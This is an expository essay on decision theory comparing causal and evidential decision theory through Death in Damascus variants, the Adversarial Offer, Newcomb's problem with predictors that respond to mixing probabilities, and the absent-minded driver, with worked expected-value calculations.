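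Harper's answer is the best possible one, but only because both kinds of mismatch have the same payoff. The ratifiable p and the best p coincide only under that condition. Suppose instead that the agent gets 150 when it alone chooses the first act and 50 when it alone chooses the second. The best p is still 0.9244, worth 16.8, but the ratifiable p rises to 0.9664 and is worth 14.7. So allowing mixed acts as options doesn't by itself justify choosing the ratifiable one.

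### Four things Death might be able to predict

Harper's Death cannot predict how an undecided traveller will act, but Ahmed's can. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, covers all four combinations of what Death can and cannot predict. The payoffs are averages.

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | stay undecided: 5 | toss: 5 − d |
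| The coin only | stay undecided: 5 | pick a city: 0 |
| How indecision ends only (Ahmed's case) | apparently, stay undecided: 0 | toss: 5 − d |
| Both | apparently, stay undecided: 0 | pick a city: 0 |

Schwarz counts two cases in which CDT does better, one draw, and one in which EDT seems to do better. He argues that if agents should be judged by their payoffs, half of these cases count against EDT.

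The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two travellers have different options. In the top two rows, the causal traveller gets an even mixture for free by staying undecided, while the evidential traveller has to pick a city or pay the merchant. An evidential traveller who could also mix evenly in his head would value that at 5, choose it, and do just as well, so CDT's lead in those rows comes from the free mixture.

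In the remaining case, Ahmed's, Skyrms values a state of indecision at the weighted average of the acts' values, which is 5 at an even split. Schwarz values it at 0 because, as when no coin was on offer, Death has foreseen how the indecision will end. The even split is therefore unstable again, and so is settling on either city. Settling on the toss is unstable too, because a traveller who is sure he will toss has no idea where Death is and can save the fee by riding straight to Aleppo. So no choice or state of indecision is an equilibrium.

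Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He asks what we would think if the fee were the traveller's arms. A traveller who is fairly sure he will toss the coin should notice that going straight to Aleppo gives him the same chance of survival with his arms intact. But this advice works only for a traveller whom Death expects to toss. If the traveller is the kind of person who follows it, Death has probably foreseen that he will ride to Aleppo and is waiting there.

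Schwarz suggests that when there is no equilibrium, decision theory might provide no guidance, or it might have a further rule for choosing among unstable states. He proposes ranking the states by what each is worth to an agent who is in it. Being settled on the toss is then worth 5 − d, and every other state is worth about 0. A causal theorist who adopts this rule agrees with Ahmed about what to do but still denies that the toss is an equilibrium.

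### Whether Death could foresee a pick but not a coin

Lu doubts that Ahmed's Death is coherent, because it is unclear how Death could know how the traveller's deliberation will end if the traveller himself can't tell. Lu considers two explanations. Death might extrapolate from the traveller's past, as a statistician would, but nothing in that past resembles having just met Death. Or Death might simulate the traveller's thinking, but the simulation would arrive at the same even split and, in Lu's view, could go no further, because whatever the traveller does next looks random even to the traveller himself.

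The second argument is mistaken because someone else may be able to predict a choice that the traveller can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that an agent could break its ties in alphabetical order. A traveller with this habit might feel exactly undecided and still be certain to go to Aleppo, and a simulation that included the habit would show this. They also note that if the agent is a deterministic computer program, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

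Lu also argues that the causal answer would be right even if Ahmed's Death were possible, using two penalty kicks as examples. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot at the last instant but leaves a small scar on his hand. The first keeper watches the kicker's muscles and face right up to the kick. The kicker should use the gadget against him, and CDT agrees, because it makes what the keeper has seen useless. The second keeper decides which way to dive when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu says that using the gadget against him would scar the kicker without improving his chances. On Lu's account, people favour Ahmed's coin because they confuse Death with the keeper who watches until the kick.

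But the keeper with closed eyes also saves 99% of penalties. If he does so against kickers who choose their own side, they score once in a hundred attempts, while a kicker who uses the gadget scores half the time. A spectator betting on the result would much rather back the kicker with the gadget, without believing that it affects the keeper. So someone can prefer the coin because of the odds alone, without the confusion that Lu describes. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists will fare badly if the problem is coherent and the traveller can't mix for free, but blames the situation, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem.

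### Objections to mixed decisions

Arntzenius and David Wallace both try to solve unstable problems with a mixed decision that the agent has no reason to regret. Plommer showed with the game-show boxes that this approach fails against a draw predictor.

Plommer's other main example comes from Andy Egan (2007). Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values a world without them at 10, his own death at −100, and not pressing at 0. He is 95% sure that he is a psychopath if he presses, and 5% sure if he doesn't. Under Arntzenius's method, Paul should press with probability 1/22. His overall credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, so pressing seems to be worth 0, the same as not pressing.

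Plommer calculates what this mixture is actually worth. If the evidence comes from the act, Paul kills himself 95% of the times he presses. Pressing with probability p is then worth −94.5p, or about −4.3 at p = 1/22. V is linear in p and highest at p = 0, so Paul should not press the button.

Suppose instead that the evidence comes from p. The probability that Paul is a psychopath is then 0.05 + 0.9p, whatever his random draw turns out to be, so

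V(p) = p(10 − 110(0.05 + 0.9p)) = 4.5p − 99p².

This peaks at about 0.05 when p = 1/44 and is exactly 0 at the ratifiable p = 1/22. So even on the reading that suits Arntzenius's method, Paul would press twice as often as he should and gain nothing. Plommer rejects this reading. He argues that if the outcome of the draw has nothing to do with Paul's mental health, then pressing gives Paul no evidence about it, which contradicts the description of the problem. He notes that Wallace also describes the evidence as coming from the button Paul presses, not from his strategy.

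Plommer also proves that if neither pure act is ratifiable in a problem with two acts, and each act is equally strong evidence about the state however the agent came to perform it, then no mixture is ratifiable either. The value of a mixture depends on what each act is worth when the agent performs it, but while the agent is unsure which act that will be, each act looks better than the mixture. In Ahmed's problem, an even mixture in the traveller's head is worth 0 if Death foresees its outcome, while each city looks worth 5. Schwarz reached the same figures from the value of indecision.

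Some philosophers have a more basic worry about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts at all. Isaac Levi denies that a person can coherently do so while still deciding. Lu finds Alan Hájek's reply to Levi the most convincing contribution to that debate, and adds that CDT's difficulty doesn't depend on such probabilities. The traveller only has to suppose that he stays in Damascus to see that he would then prefer Aleppo.

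A mixing probability isn't a credence, though, so the traveller could choose one even if Levi is right. By handing the decision to a coin of known bias, he sets the chances of his acts without having to predict them. A credence of one half doesn't set those chances. A traveller who breaks ties alphabetically may be half sure that he will stay, but his p for Aleppo is 1. For Harper's internal chance device to work, the traveller's reasoning must produce even chances as well as even credences. Even if it does, he has chosen only his odds, and whether Death can foresee the draw depends on abilities of Death's that the traveller's deliberation can't change.

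### A seller who fills the box you won't buy

In Ahmed's problem, a traveller who follows CDT gives up an even chance of survival, but no option would have made him safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which someone who follows CDT gives up money he could have kept for certain. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

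Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so on average he gets back $0.75 of his dollar. A buyer who follows EDT therefore buys nothing. Under CDT, he reasons that the money is already in place and that at least one box is full, because the seller predicted at most one purchase. His probabilities for the two boxes being full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more and seems worth at least $1.50. He buys that box expecting to make at least $0.50, although once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

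The seller doesn't have to predict very accurately. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and the prize is $2.10. Under CDT, the better box is worth at least $1.05, but the buyer receives about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above one half is enough if the seller sets the prize correctly, and people are often at least that predictable. They mention an online program that plays rock, paper, scissors by looking for patterns in its opponent's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

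All this assumes that the buyer can't randomise in a way that the seller fails to predict. If he can, and he always buys one of the boxes, let p be the probability that he buys B1. Suppose the seller predicts only his odds. She imagines him buying B1 with the same probability p, by an independent draw, and fills the other box. He finds the money if he buys B1 when she expected B2, or B2 when she expected B1, and each of these happens with probability p(1−p). His expected gain in dollars is

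V(p) = 3·2p(1−p) − 1.

Buying the same box every time loses the whole dollar, because this seller always predicts a pure act correctly. An even mixture gains $0.50 on average, the most the buyer can get, and any p between about 0.21 and 0.79 makes a profit. To match the original accuracy, suppose the seller's imagined purchase is switched to the other box a quarter of the time. Then V(p) = 3p(1−p) − 0.25, which gives the original average loss of $0.25 for either pure act and still peaks at $0.50 when p is one half.

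So walking away from the offer isn't always best. Against a seller who knows the buyer's odds but not how the coin will land, the buyer should mix evenly, and this is also the only ratifiable choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a causal theorist who insists on ratifiability would profit in this way. But ordinary CDT always rates at least one of the boxes as highly as a coin toss. When the options tie, it allows the buyer to choose by habit, which the seller can predict, and an extra cent in B1 may remove the tie. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe sellers who empty both boxes if they foresee or see a coin toss, and mixing doesn't help against them.

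### Paying to avoid the offer

A second version of the offer makes the buyer's average loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she promises not to offer them if the buyer pays her $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT treats his own purchase on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book, a series of deals that together guarantee a loss. They stress that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain his change of mind. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal agent changes its mind about one-boxing when the predictor makes her forecast, because its choice can no longer affect the boxes.

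Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT under attack, in which the buyer evaluates the boxes with the credences he had before deliberating. On Schwarz's version, an act must be best at the moment of choice, and by then the buyer expects the box he has chosen to be empty. He should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes $0.50 on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an evidential buyer who buys nothing. But as in the top half of Schwarz's table, the two buyers have different options. An evidential buyer who could choose p would mix evenly and make the same amount.

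If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, Schwarz again finds no equilibrium. Even declining is unstable, because a buyer who is sure he will decline should expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but he can also understand the view that no choice is rational or irrational here. On that view, paying on Monday makes sense if the buyer expects to act foolishly on Tuesday. Schwarz doesn't think CDT has led the buyer into a certain loss, because it hasn't recommended the purchase.

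A causal theorist could instead change how the buyer handles uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might use several probability distributions, including one in which B1 is probably empty and one in which B2 is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better under every distribution. This protects him from the loss, but he gives up $0.50 if he can mix unpredictably.

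Defenders of CDT often reply that anyone can invent a situation that rewards one way of deciding and punishes another. Lu imagines a demon that punishes people for deliberating as causal decision theorists, which would hardly show that they are irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that for any theory, some problem exists in which it does worse than a rival, but they reply that such a demon doesn't make its victims give up money voluntarily. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can refuse and lose nothing, and the seller responds only to which box the buyer will buy, regardless of how the buyer decides.

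The reply has more force against Ahmed. His Death treats two travellers differently even though both go to Aleppo half the time. The traveller who tosses the merchant's coin has an even chance of survival, and the one who makes up his own mind has almost none. Their chances differ only because Ahmed stipulates that Death can predict the traveller's own decision but not the coin. If Death knew only the odds, an even mixture would be worth 5 whether the traveller tossed a coin or made up his own mind, and he would have no reason to pay for the coin.

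## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads your probability of one-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-box) or take both (two-box). A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a shorter version, in which the agent receives the opaque box either way and decides only whether to take the small sum as well.

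Unlike the traveller choosing a city to avoid Death, the agent in Newcomb's problem has an option that is better in every case. Two-boxing brings exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty, but people who two-box usually find it empty. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment considers an agent who is 99% confident that the predictor is right. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, while under CDT two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

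In most versions the predictor foresees the act itself. Bell and colleagues use a predictor who knows the agent's probabilities instead. They find this more realistic for computer programs, which can act pseudo-randomly even when their source code gives away the odds. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes and f(p) the probability that the opaque box is full. If utility is proportional to money, then

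V(p) = 1,000,000·f(p) + 1,000·(1−p).

### Why two-boxing is always the ratifiable choice

If the box is full with a fixed probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1−p), which has slope −1,000 in p for every q. The fixed-probability calculation therefore always gives p = 0, so p = 0 is the only ratifiable choice whatever rule the predictor follows. No value of q makes the agent indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing, whereas in the penalty kick some diving odds made the kicker indifferent between the two sides.

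The reaction effect is 1,000,000·f′(p), so raising p increases V wherever the slope of f is above 0.001. Adding one percentage point to p costs the agent $10 on average, so it is worth doing if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001 percentage points.

The visible $1,000 is worth the same whether or not the million is there, so the payoffs add no curvature, and V can curve only where f does. (In the notation of the formula for matching odds, a+d−b−c is zero.) The table gives the results for four rules. Always two-boxing yields $1,000 under each.

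| When the predictor fills the box | f(p) | Best p | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability p | p | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If p is above 1/2 | 1 above 1/2, otherwise 0 | none | V approaches $1,000,500 |
| Only if the agent is certain to one-box | 1 at p = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If either of two sampled choices is one-boxing | 1 − (1−p)² | 0.9995 | $1,000,000.25 |

### Filling the box with probability p

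In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asked why nobody can escape the paradox by flipping a coin. Aaronson answered with a predictor who fills the box with probability p if you one-box with probability p. Your expected payoff is then V(p) = 1,000 + 999,000p, which rises in a straight line from $1,000 if you always two-box to $1,000,000 if you always one-box. Flipping a fair coin gives $500,500 on average. Aaronson concluded that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox, which is true under this rule only because f is a straight line.

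A predictor that foresaw the draw perfectly would produce the same V. The payoffs add, so the average depends on how often the box is full and how often the agent takes the $1,000, but not on how often both happen together. The traveller's outcome, by contrast, depended on whether Death could foresee the coin.

The same reasoning applies to predictors who make mistakes. If the predictor foresees the act with accuracy R, the box is full with probability Rp + (1−R)(1−p), which has a slope of 2R − 1. This slope exceeds 0.001 when R is above 0.5005. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives the same threshold for EDT. The choice depends on how much f increases with p, so one-boxing can have the higher expected payoff even when f is low. Neal imagines a predictor who is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing then raises the chance of a full box from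 0.1 to 0.2 and the expected payoff from $101,000 to $200,000, although 80% of one-boxers get nothing. Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would one-box in that case.

### Filling the box if p is above one half

Suppose the predictor fills the box only when one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. For p up to 1/2, the box is empty and V(p) is 1,000(1−p). Above 1/2, the box is full and V(p) is 1,000,000 + 1,000(1−p), which increases as p falls towards 1/2. At p = 0.51 it is $1,000,490, and at p = 0.501 it is $1,000,499. But at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and V is $500. The agent can bring V as close to $1,000,500 as it likes but can't reach it, so there is no best p.

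Such cases also arise without predictors. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, an immortal agent may name any number r above 0 and receives 1 − r units of utility. Naming r/2 would always have been better than naming r. Likewise, an agent with p = 1/2 + δ could always gain another 500δ dollars by halving δ.

Jitendranath holds that rational agents ought to choose the best alternative when there is one, and contrasts this with Michael Slote's view that a good enough choice is justified. Here there is no best probability, so even a strict optimiser has to accept one that could be improved on. Some choices are still better than others. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* makes this point about a game in which an agent saves more people by naming a higher number, so that no number is best. In the same way, p = 0.3 is a bad choice,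 because every p above 1/2 is worth about a million dollars more.

A sensible approach is to decide how large a loss the agent can ignore. Dixon, writing about firms, uses the term epsilon-optimisation for choosing an action whose payoff is within a small amount, epsilon, of the optimum. With $1,000,500 as the benchmark, any p above 1/2 is within a dollar if it is at most 0.501, and within a cent if it is at most 0.50001. Moving p closer to 1/2 also increases the risk of losing the million if the agent's coin is slightly off or the predictor misjudges it. Choosing 0.51 costs $10 compared with the benchmark and leaves some room for error.

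A best p exists if the predictor also fills the box at exactly 1/2, in which case it is 1/2. One also exists if the predictor has to estimate p from a sample. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the agent three times and goes with the majority. The box is then full with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the best p is about 0.99983, worth eight cents more than certain one-boxing. With 1,001 simulations, the best p would be about 0.571, worth about $1,000,426. A larger sample brings the best p closer to 1/2, but for any finite sample f is continuous, so a best p exists.

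An agent that settles on p = 0.51 under the original rule knows that the box is full. If its coin then comes up for one-boxing, it has to leave $1,000 behind when it is already certain of the million. Neal describes a similar case and points out that the prediction is then certain to be right if the agent one-boxes and wrong if it two-boxes. The act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, applied at this stage, also recommends taking both. As with the kicker, the plan works only for an agent that will act on the result of its coin toss.

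### Nozick's rule against randomising

Nozick excluded plans to randomise. As Neal notes, an endnote to Nozick's 1969 paper specifies that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to randomise. Nozick repeated the condition in 1974 when he responded to readers' letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, published in Scientific American.

Under this rule V(p) is 1,000(1−p) for every p below 1, and $1,000,000 at p = 1. An agent that chooses to one-box with probability 0.999 averages $1, less than the $1,000 it would get by always two-boxing. The best choice is p = 1. f jumps there, as it did at one half, but this time V is highest at the jump itself, so the maximum exists.

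One reason to want such a condition is that no predictor can be 90% reliable about both acts of an agent that decides by tossing a coin the predictor can't foresee. If the box is full with probability q, the prediction is right with probability q when the agent one-boxes and 1 − q when it two-boxes, and these add up to 1. The usual description of the problem, in which the predictor is equally reliable whichever act the agent performs, applies only to agents that don't randomise in this way.

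Neal nevertheless considers the restriction unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. What counts as randomising is also unclear. In one of his examples, a person one-boxes if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. If the predictor knows the number, p is already 0 or 1, as with the traveller who breaks ties alphabetically. Nozick's condition makes the contents depend on how the agent decides as well as on p. It settles whether to mix by penalising mixing, so it doesn't show whether mixing would otherwise be worthwhile.

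### Filling the box if either of two samples one-boxes

Suppose instead that the predictor samples the agent's choice twice, independently, and fills the box if at least one sample is one-boxing. The box stays empty only if both samples two-box, so f(p) = 1 − (1−p)² and

V′(p) = 2,000,000(1−p) − 1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.9995, which is worth $1,000,000.25. The agent gains 25 cents by two-boxing once in 2,000 times.

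Mixing matters much more when the visible prize is larger. If the transparent box contains $500,000, the slope is 2,000,000(1−p) − 500,000 and the best p is 0.75. The opaque box is then full with probability 15/16, which contributes $937,500 to the expected payoff. The agent also takes the visible prize a quarter of the time, which adds $125,000. The expected total is $1,062,500, compared with $1,000,000 for always one-boxing and $500,000 for always two-boxing.

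Mixing helps because each increase in p adds less to the chance of a full box than the one before. Near p = 1, if one sample comes up two-boxing, the other almost certainly comes up one-boxing, so the agent can occasionally two-box with little risk of losing the million. If the predictor filled the box only when both samples came up one-boxing, f(p) would be p² and the last increases in p would add the most. V would then curve upwards, and with the same $500,000 prize the best choice would be p = 1.

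Under the two-sample rule, one-boxing some of the time can be worthwhile even when the visible prize is larger than the hidden one. With $1,200,000 in the transparent box, always two-boxing brings $1,200,000, but one-boxing with probability 0.4 brings $1,360,000 on average. The agent gives up the visible prize 40% of the time but gets the hidden $1,000,000 64% of the time.

### The argument from dominance

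Two-boxers reject all these calculations once the predictor has acted. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every possible state, and two-boxers hold that an agent who can't affect the state should never choose a dominated act. Kment presents a related argument, which he traces to Nozick. An agent who knew what was in the opaque box would take both boxes, whatever it contained. The actual agent can therefore be sure that its better-informed self would take both boxes, and should do the same.

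Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Scientific American with a solution, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Many objected that dominance reasoning is valid only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the box are not. Nozick had rejected this objection in 1969 because of cases like the following. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them had a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, because the man's career can't change who his father is.

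Nozick did not think such an example decides the matter by itself. He thought anyone who offers a parallel case also has to explain why it is clearer than Newcomb's problem. He also asked this of one-boxers such as Robert Heppe, a reader who thought the problem was equivalent to one in which the agent moves first and openly.

The same response function could describe both parallels. Take f(p) = p. If the predictor watches the agent commit to p and then fills the box with that probability, everyone agrees that p should be 1. Now suppose instead that nobody predicts anything and a gene influences both people's mixing probabilities and the contents of their boxes, so that a fraction p of the people who mix with probability p find the million. V is the same function as before, but Nozick's reasoning about the father now favours taking both boxes. The shape of f therefore can't settle whether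 an agent may count the reaction effect, though it does determine whether the two sides disagree about what to do. If f(p) never exceeds f(0) by more than p/1000, two-boxing is also best for an agent that maximises V.

Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor makes her prediction. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time by an unknown method, perhaps using church membership or library records. A resident's choice is evidence of which group they resemble, and so of what the predictor did. Neal argues that taking both boxes would clearly be right if the resident knew the details of these connections, whatever they were, so it is also right when the resident doesn't know them. He makes an exception for a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent might then be the simulation, whose choice would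 determine what goes into the box.

### Replies to dominance

According to Neal, Arif Ahmed answers a version of the better-informed-self argument by denying that the agent faces the same problem before and after it gets the information. The agent's act is evidence of what is in the box only until it gets the information, so the rational act can change at that point. This reply doesn't refute CDT, but it shows that the argument relies on the disputed assumption that evidence without causal influence is irrelevant to the choice.

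Leslie (1991) tries to find a substitute for causal influence. He imagines a universe whose two halves match, so that each person has an exact double in the other half. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causation for ensuring that something happens. But a distribution predictor doesn't match the agent's draw, so an agent with p = 0.75 makes nothing certain by one-boxing on any one occasion. At most it quasi-causes the odds by choosing p. Leslie's argument therefore supports maximising V over p but gives the agent no reason to follow its draw afterwards.

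Kment rejects the general form of the dominance principle, although he thinks that two-boxing is right in some versions of the problem. On his theory, an agent should evaluate its options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its act, evaluate them by CDT on the assumption that they don't, and take a weighted average of the two evaluations. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is $979,000 better by EDT, and two-boxing is $1,000 better by CDT. If the predictor is equally reliable on both assumptions, one-boxing has the higher average once EDT's weight is just over one in a thousand. Someone who follows Kment would therefore take both boxes only if they were almost certain that nothing beyond their influence determines their act.

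### Do predictors reward irrationality?

One-boxers point out that their method makes people rich. The standard reply, given in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational dispositions, but this is no reason to leave money behind once the box is full or empty. Nozick adds that two-boxers expect to get only $1,000 and don't believe they are outwitting the predictor, but still think taking both boxes is best. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American*, argued that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice.

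The charge of rewarding irrationality fits Nozick's condition on randomising well, because that predictor responds to how the agent decides, but it fits the other rules less well. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the two-sample predictor pays the most to agents that one-box three-quarters of the time, while a predictor with f(p) = p pays the most to those that always one-box. No single value of p does best against both, but an agent can do best against each by working out V for that predictor. A two-boxer can answer that every p above 0 is irrational and that the rules differ only in how much irrationality they reward.

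The two sides agree about what to do before the prediction. Some of the letter-writers said they would decide to one-box if the predictor hadn't yet made her prediction. A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute, and Nozick remarks that they gave the predictor too little credit. A causal agent can do better by committing itself in advance. With the $500,000 prize and the two-sample rule, it would pay up to $562,500 before the prediction for a device that makes it one-box with probability 0.75. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the agent would pay up to $375,000 to get rid of the device, because it could then take the visible prize every time. One-boxers find this reversal hard to defend, since the agent has learned nothing new about the contents. Causal theorists reply that the device could affect the contents only before the prediction. But the device doesn't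 help an agent that can remove it at a price it would accept, if the predictor knows this. The agent's p is 0, so the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with the $500,000 minus whatever it paid.

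## The absent-minded driver

An agent's odds can also count twice because it faces the same choice twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while still in the bar.

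Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, meaning that the agent can't tell apart two decision points on the same path. It needn't involve a failing memory. They mention a reading by Isbell (1957), in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share interests and act at different times on the same instructions.

Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, he has to use the same probability at both. Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit, with an independent draw each time. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so

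V(p) = 4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of the expected value is 4 − 6p, so the best probability of continuing is p = 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3. Always leaving gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and a fair coin gives 1.25. The other side is the driver himself at the other exit, where he continues with the same probability.

The driver has to toss the coin at each exit. If he tossed it once in the bar and did the same thing at both exits, he would never get home. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that randomising at the decision points can beat every pure plan only when the agent is absentminded.

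### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. In 900 trips, he comes to the first exit 900 times and to the second about 600 times. Of the roughly 1,500 exits he sees, three fifths are first exits, so when he sees one, it seems reasonable for him to give credence α = 3/5 to its being the first.

He now reconsiders his plan. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1−p), or 4 − 3p. He therefore wants the p that maximises

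α(4p − 3p²) + (1−α)(4 − 3p).

With α fixed, the maximum is at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 3/5. Changing from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical, because the driver's preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

The same thing happens without a coin. A driver who plans always to continue gives credence 1/2 to being at each exit, so leaving seems worth 2 and continuing 1. But if he concludes that he would also have left at the first exit, he must be at the first exit now and should continue.

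Acting on the second thoughts doesn't help the driver. If he has them at every exit, he continues with probability 1/3 and averages V(1/3) = 1, no better than always ending up at the motel. His α is also wrong, because with p = 1/3, three out of every four exits he reaches are first exits. With α = 3/4 the formula gives p = 1/2, and repeatedly updating α and p brings p towards 4/9, where it stops changing. Piccione and Rubinstein call this plan time consistent. It averages about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

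### Changing only the present act

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this leads to inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and that he knows he would reason the same way at the other. In the calculation that gave 1/3, a driver at the first exit instead chose a new p for both exits.

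Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* sets out their alternative. Let q be the probability of continuing at the other exit, and hold it fixed. The driver's credence that he is at the first exit is then 1/(1+q). Continuing there leads to the second exit, where his prospects are worth 4 − 3q. His expected payoff from continuing now with probability p is

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q),

which has slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) in p. If q is below 2/3, he should certainly continue, and if it is above 2/3, he should certainly leave. At q = 2/3 both acts are worth 1.6. Leaving brings 4 with credence 2/5, while continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second. The plan he made in the bar is therefore ratifiable, and no other plan is.

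Arbital asks how a driver who is indifferent between all values of p comes to choose 2/3. The calculation gives him no reason to follow the coin, and if he always breaks the tie by continuing, he ends up at the motel. But he has no reason to ignore the coin either, because the result doesn't indicate which exit he is at, and both acts are still worth 1.6 after he sees it. The kicker, by contrast, was tempted to ignore his coin.

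Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded by their critics and replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They consider it plausible, but not compulsory, to assume that the driver controls only his present act. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" makes him believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

Which calculation is right depends on whether a change of mind carries over to the next exit and on how often the driver can change his mind. Suppose a stranger picks one of the 1,500 exits at random and lets the driver reset his coin there for the rest of that trip. Resetting it to 1/3 would then be correct, because he has used the old coin up to that point, and would be worth 1.8 on average. But if the driver could reconsider at every exit, he would already have changed his coin at the first, and α = 3/5 would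 no longer be correct.

### Why holding the other exit fixed works here

Holding the other side's odds fixed misled the kicker and the traveller facing Statistical Death, but it leads the driver to the best p. To see why, let W(p₁, p₂) be the value of a trip on which he continues with probability p₁ at the first exit and p₂ at the second. Then W(p₁, p₂) = p₁(4 − 3p₂), and V(p) = W(p, p). By the chain rule,

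V′(p) = ∂W/∂p₁ + ∂W/∂p₂ = (4 − 3p) + (−3p) = 4 − 6p.

Continuing gains the driver 4 − 3q at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. The gain is positive for every q, so a driver who knew he was at the first exit would always continue, and one who knew he was at the second would always leave. A driver who doesn't know where he is has to consider both possibilities. He is at the second exit on average q times for every time he is at the first, so the weighted sum is (4 − 3q) − 3q, which is V′(q). Dividing by 1 + q, so that the credences add up to 1, doesn't change where the sum is zero.

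The formulas for matching odds confirm this. If the driver knew which exit he was at, the two kinds of mismatch would be worth 4 and 0. Itzhak Gilboa, another critic, replaces the driver with two agents who each have an even chance of facing the first exit. Each kind of mismatch is then worth 2 on average, so the best p and the ratifiable p are both 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think of a drive home as a game between two agents. They also point out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. This gives an average payoff of 2, which a single absent-minded driver can't achieve.

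### The theorem for exact copies

The driver's credences follow a general rule, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding. An agent's credence that it is at a particular decision point should equal the expected number of visits to that point, divided by the expected number of visits to all the points it can't tell apart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if an agent has these credences and varies only its present act, every optimal plan is ratifiable. The plan may involve any number of decision points, as long as the agent uses the same probabilities at all of them and each draw is independent. (Copies whose odds follow the agent's along a curve, instead of matching them exactly, need further treatment.)

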